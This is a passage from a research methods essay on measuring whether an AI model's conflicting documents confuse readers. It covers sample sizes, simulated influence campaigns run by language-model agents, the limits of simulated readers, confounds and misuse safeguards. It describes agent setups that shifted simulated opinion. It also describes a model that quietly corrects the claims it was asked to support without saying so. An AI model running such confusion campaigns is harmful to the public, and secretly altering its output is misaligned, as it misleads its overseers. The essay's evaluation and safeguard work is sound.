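So far, the experiment tests the effect of conflicting documents in general. To test a particular model, the researcher also needs a comparison set of conflicting documents that people or an older model wrote from the same instructions. Without it, a rise in "don't know" answers might mean only that conflicting documents are confusing, whoever writes them.

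### How many readers it takes

For two groups of equal size, the number of people needed in each is about

*n* = 7.85 × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²,

where *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the expected shares of "don't know" answers. The number 7.85 gives an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5 percent significance level. In Vaccari and Chadwick's deepfake experiment, the shares were 27.5 percent with the reveal and about 35 percent without it. To detect a rise of that size, the calculation is

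7.85 × (0.199 + 0.228) / 0.075² ≈ 600.

Five collections would therefore need 3,000 people. Detecting a rise of two points, from 27.5 to 29.5 percent, would require about 8,000 people per collection, or 40,000 in all.

Making several comparisons requires more people. If the researcher makes four and wants to keep the overall risk of a false alarm at 5 percent, a simple correction raises the 600 to about 850. Measuring whether conflict does more damage in bulk is harder, because chance affects all four percentages in the calculation. Even without the correction, detecting an extra 7.5 percentage points would take roughly 1,200 people per collection.

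If 27.5 percent of people were unsure in each group of 600, the margin of error on the difference would be about 5 percentage points either way. A real rise within that margin could still leave thousands more people unsure in a city of a million. The developer should decide before the experiment how large a rise would be unacceptable, and recruit enough people to detect it.

### Simulated campaigns

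Experiments of this size are expensive, and few can reproduce a whole social network. *IO Factory* (Olejnik, Dong and colleagues, 2026) therefore simulated one with 10,000 "civilians" played by a language model. Half of the runs added 1,000 campaign accounts guided by a simulated manager. Each was paired with a run that had the same civilians and rules but no campaign. The study ran 13 pairs for a campaign to increase trust in Russia and support for eating insects, and another 13 for a campaign to reduce trust in public institutions.

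Civilians have a score from 0 to 10 for each attitude. When a civilian sees a relevant post, a judging model rates how persuasive it is and which way it points. A formula multiplies these ratings by other factors, including the civilian's trust in the source, and adds the result to the score. The measure of success is

lift = *q* × (change in average score with the campaign − change without it),

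where *q* is 1 if the campaign wants to raise the score and −1 if it wants to lower it. The lift was 0.130 for trust in Russia, 0.132 for eating insects and 0.336 for distrust of institutions. Olejnik and colleagues also ran a simulation with 100,000 civilians and 10,000 campaign accounts, to show that the software could handle it.

All three lifts were statistically significant, but that reflects how consistent the simulation is from run to run. The researchers chose the formula that turns posts into attitude changes, so the simulation shows what follows from their assumptions but can't test them. They state that the results do not estimate real-world persuasion.

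The simulation would also be poorly suited to studying confusion, because it scores each civilian's attitudes but not how sure she is of them. If one post raises her score by 0.02 and a contradictory one lowers it by 0.02, her score returns to its original value, even if the same two posts would have left a real reader unsure what to believe.

*LLM Agents Make Collective Belief Dynamics Programmable* (He, Shen and colleagues, 2026) came closer to measuring doubt because it sorted opinions into for, against and "not inferrable". In the study, 200 simulated people based on the histories of Reddit users discussed four subjects for 50 rounds. The researchers then repeated the discussions with 80 AI agents that argued against the initial majority. The table shows the percentage of simulated people in each category at the end, without and with the agents.

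| Subject | On the agents' side, without | With | No clear position, without | With |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capitalism | 2.0 | 35.2 | 8.5 | 6.0 |
| Brexit | 8.0 | 29.5 | 81.0 | 69.5 |
| Abortion | 7.5 | 20.0 | 8.0 | 4.0 |
| Feminism | 0.0 | 0.5 | 20.5 | 24.0 |

The agents won people over on three subjects, and the number of simulated people without a clear position fell. That number rose only on feminism, where He and colleagues think the agents neutralised some supporters without converting them. People running a confusion campaign would want that kind of result, but the increase was seven of 200 simulated people, which could easily be chance. A post may also lack a clear position because its writer changed the subject.

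The simulated people were probably too easily led. In a group of 50, a single AI agent whose posts everyone saw raised the share on its side from 10.4 to 42.9 percent. One persistent commenter probably couldn't convert a third of a real group. When He and colleagues removed the 80 agents from the abortion discussion after 30 rounds, the agents' side was still 5.5 points stronger at the end, compared with 1 point if the agents left after ten rounds. This suggests that a group can sustain a shifted opinion by itself. But the simulated people did nothing except take part in the discussion, so the result can't show how long such a shift would last in ordinary life.

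### What simulated readers can stand in for

Simulated people are most useful for predicting averages, though even there their record is mixed. *Answering the persona, not the person* (2026) describes 57 surveys about personal-care products in which simulated customers ranked the products about 90 percent as reliably as real customers who answered twice. It also cites a review of 25 studies, some of which found that simulations were accurate and others that they distorted particular groups' views. *Probable but Not Valid* (2026) reports that simulations have predicted the results of survey experiments about as well as human forecasters. A researcher could reasonably use simulated people to find unclear documents and to guess which collections will differ most before paying any participants.

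A test of confusion needs to measure how much people's answers vary and which answers occur together, as well as the averages. *ChatGPT is not A Man but Das Man* (2025) found that simulated opinions varied much less than real ones and exaggerated how common the main opinion was. *Silicon Sampling via Cross-Survey Transfer* (2026) had partly different results. Its language models preserved more of the variety in people's answers than a standard statistical method did, but opinions with little connection to a person's party were hard to predict, and someone's view of what killed some fish is likely to be one of these. In *Silicon Samples Match the Answers but Not the Respondents* (2026), every language model was worse at reproducing each person's combination of answers than a crude method that drew each answer separately. A researcher therefore shouldn't use simulated readers to learn whether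 the people who become unsure are also the ones who lose trust.

"Don't know" answers are a particular gap in simulations of people. *Mitigating Social Desirability Bias in Random Silicon Sampling* (2025) removes them before comparing simulated answers with real ones, and leaves it to future work to simulate people who can decline to answer. Its results therefore can't show whether simulated people become unsure when real people do. A language model can also read thirty documents in seconds without getting bored, so it can't show when a tired resident would give up.

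A poor simulation can also rank models wrongly. *A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability Using Probabilistic Belief Tracing* (Moore, Goodman and colleagues, 2026) compared five language models with a program that only repeated that a statement was true or false. Against an ordinary simulated reader, this program ranked second of the six. In one case it moved the reader's belief by 0.89 on a scale from 0 to 1, whereas a real argument from GPT-5 had moved it by less than 0.003.

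Moore and colleagues then built a simulated reader that stores related beliefs in a Bayesian network, a set of probabilities linked so that a change in one affects others. Against this reader, the repeating program came last. A language model rated how human the conversations looked, giving this reader 81 out of 100, real people 80 and the ordinary simulated reader 65. That is encouraging, but the new reader did only slightly better than the ordinary one when the researchers compared the simulated readers' final beliefs with those of real people. They also tested the repeating program only on simulated readers. Since repetition does make claims more believable to people, some of the simulated readers' response to the program may be realistic.

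Simulated readers can help prepare the experiment, but they cannot replace its human participants until someone shows that the simulations say "don't know" and stop searching when people do. *When Synthetic Users Fail* (2026) warns against treating plausible language as valid evidence, which applies particularly here because a model can easily write a convincing paragraph about how confused it is.

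### How the experiment can mislead

Tired participants may look confused. The long agreeing collection shows how many people give up on thirty documents of any kind, but conflicting documents may also be more tiring to read. The researcher could follow the main task with a short, unrelated attention test. If people who read the conflicting collection do worse on it than people who read the agreeing one, tiredness probably explains part of the result. She should report that part separately but not subtract it as an error, since some campaigns succeed by wearing people out.

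Some people will leave the study. If 15 percent abandon the conflicting collection and 5 percent abandon the agreeing one, the remaining groups are no longer comparable, and those who found the task hopeless may be missing from the results. The researcher should report departures as an outcome and, where possible, ask everyone who leaves one question about why.

Other participants will give the documents to a chatbot. *A Penny for Your Prompts* (2026) used signs such as copying and pasting to identify survey participants who had probably used a chatbot. Of these, 67.4 percent passed a simple comprehension check, compared with 90.9 percent of the others. If a tenth of the participants in each group used a chatbot and its answers were the same for every collection, a rise of 7.5 points would shrink to 6.75, and the researcher would need about 735 people per group instead of 600. Excluding chatbot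 users could bias the comparison, because people facing thirty conflicting documents have more reason to seek help. She could also add a group that is allowed to use a chatbot, since many residents would research the fish that way.

A model can also spoil the experiment by correcting the claims it was asked to support without disclosing it. If four of the seven documents blaming hot weather also mention the solvent, readers might answer correctly, and the researcher might conclude that the model is bad at confusing people. She should check every document for such corrections before the experiment begins.

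Asking people questions often during the research would show when they lose confidence. Moore and colleagues warn, however, that repeated questions can change behaviour and may encourage people to keep their answers steady. One solution is to question a random half of the participants only at the beginning and end. Averages can also hide differences between people. In Moore and colleagues' study, the researchers tracked some people's beliefs through a conversation. About half of these people barely changed their beliefs, while the rest shifted a lot early on and then partly moved back.

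The effect may also fade within days, as the effects of warnings about misinformation have done. A second survey a week later would show whether it lasts, but by then people may have forgotten about the fish. The researcher should compare the other groups with the group that read the long collection of texts that agree, because that group will have forgotten things too. If a quarter of participants don't return, she needs to start with 800 people per group to keep 600.

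### Protecting participants and limiting misuse

Researchers who set out to confuse people have to explain the experiment to them afterwards. For their study of persuasion, Moore and colleagues obtained approval from an ethics board, asked for informed consent, warned participants about contentious subjects and let them stop at any time. Afterwards, they told participants that they had been talking to a language model. Researchers studying confusion should also tell participants in advance that some of the documents may be wrong. The warning may make them more suspicious, but everyone receives it, so the groups remain comparable.

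At the end, the researcher should explain which documents were misleading and how she knows, then ask the main question again. If many people are still unsure, she should improve the explanation before anyone else takes part. This conflicts with the survey a week later, because she can't measure how long confusion lasts after clearing it up. She can delay the explanation for a week at little risk if the documents are about an invented river, but if they are about a vaccine, someone might miss an appointment in the meantime.

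Participants have no personal stake in an invented question, so they may give up sooner than they would on a question that affected them. They also have no political reason to prefer one explanation. A second experiment could use a settled but harmless question, such as why a ship sank a century ago. For questions about health or elections, it would be safer to study campaigns that people have already encountered.

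The website that hosts the documents should require a login and block search engines, because chatbots might otherwise later cite the documents as if the river were real. The researcher can publish the design, the results and the reliable documents, but share the misleading ones only with researchers who agree to keep them private. The instructions used to produce the misleading documents need even more care, because someone could reuse them on another subject. Limited release makes it harder for others to check the work, so at least one independent team should have access to everything.

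Moore and colleagues warn that better measurements of persuasion could also help people manipulate others more effectively. The same is true of measuring confusion. A developer needs to know whether its model exceeds a limit set in advance, and it can learn this from one fixed collection of documents, without revising them after each round to see which version confuses the most people.
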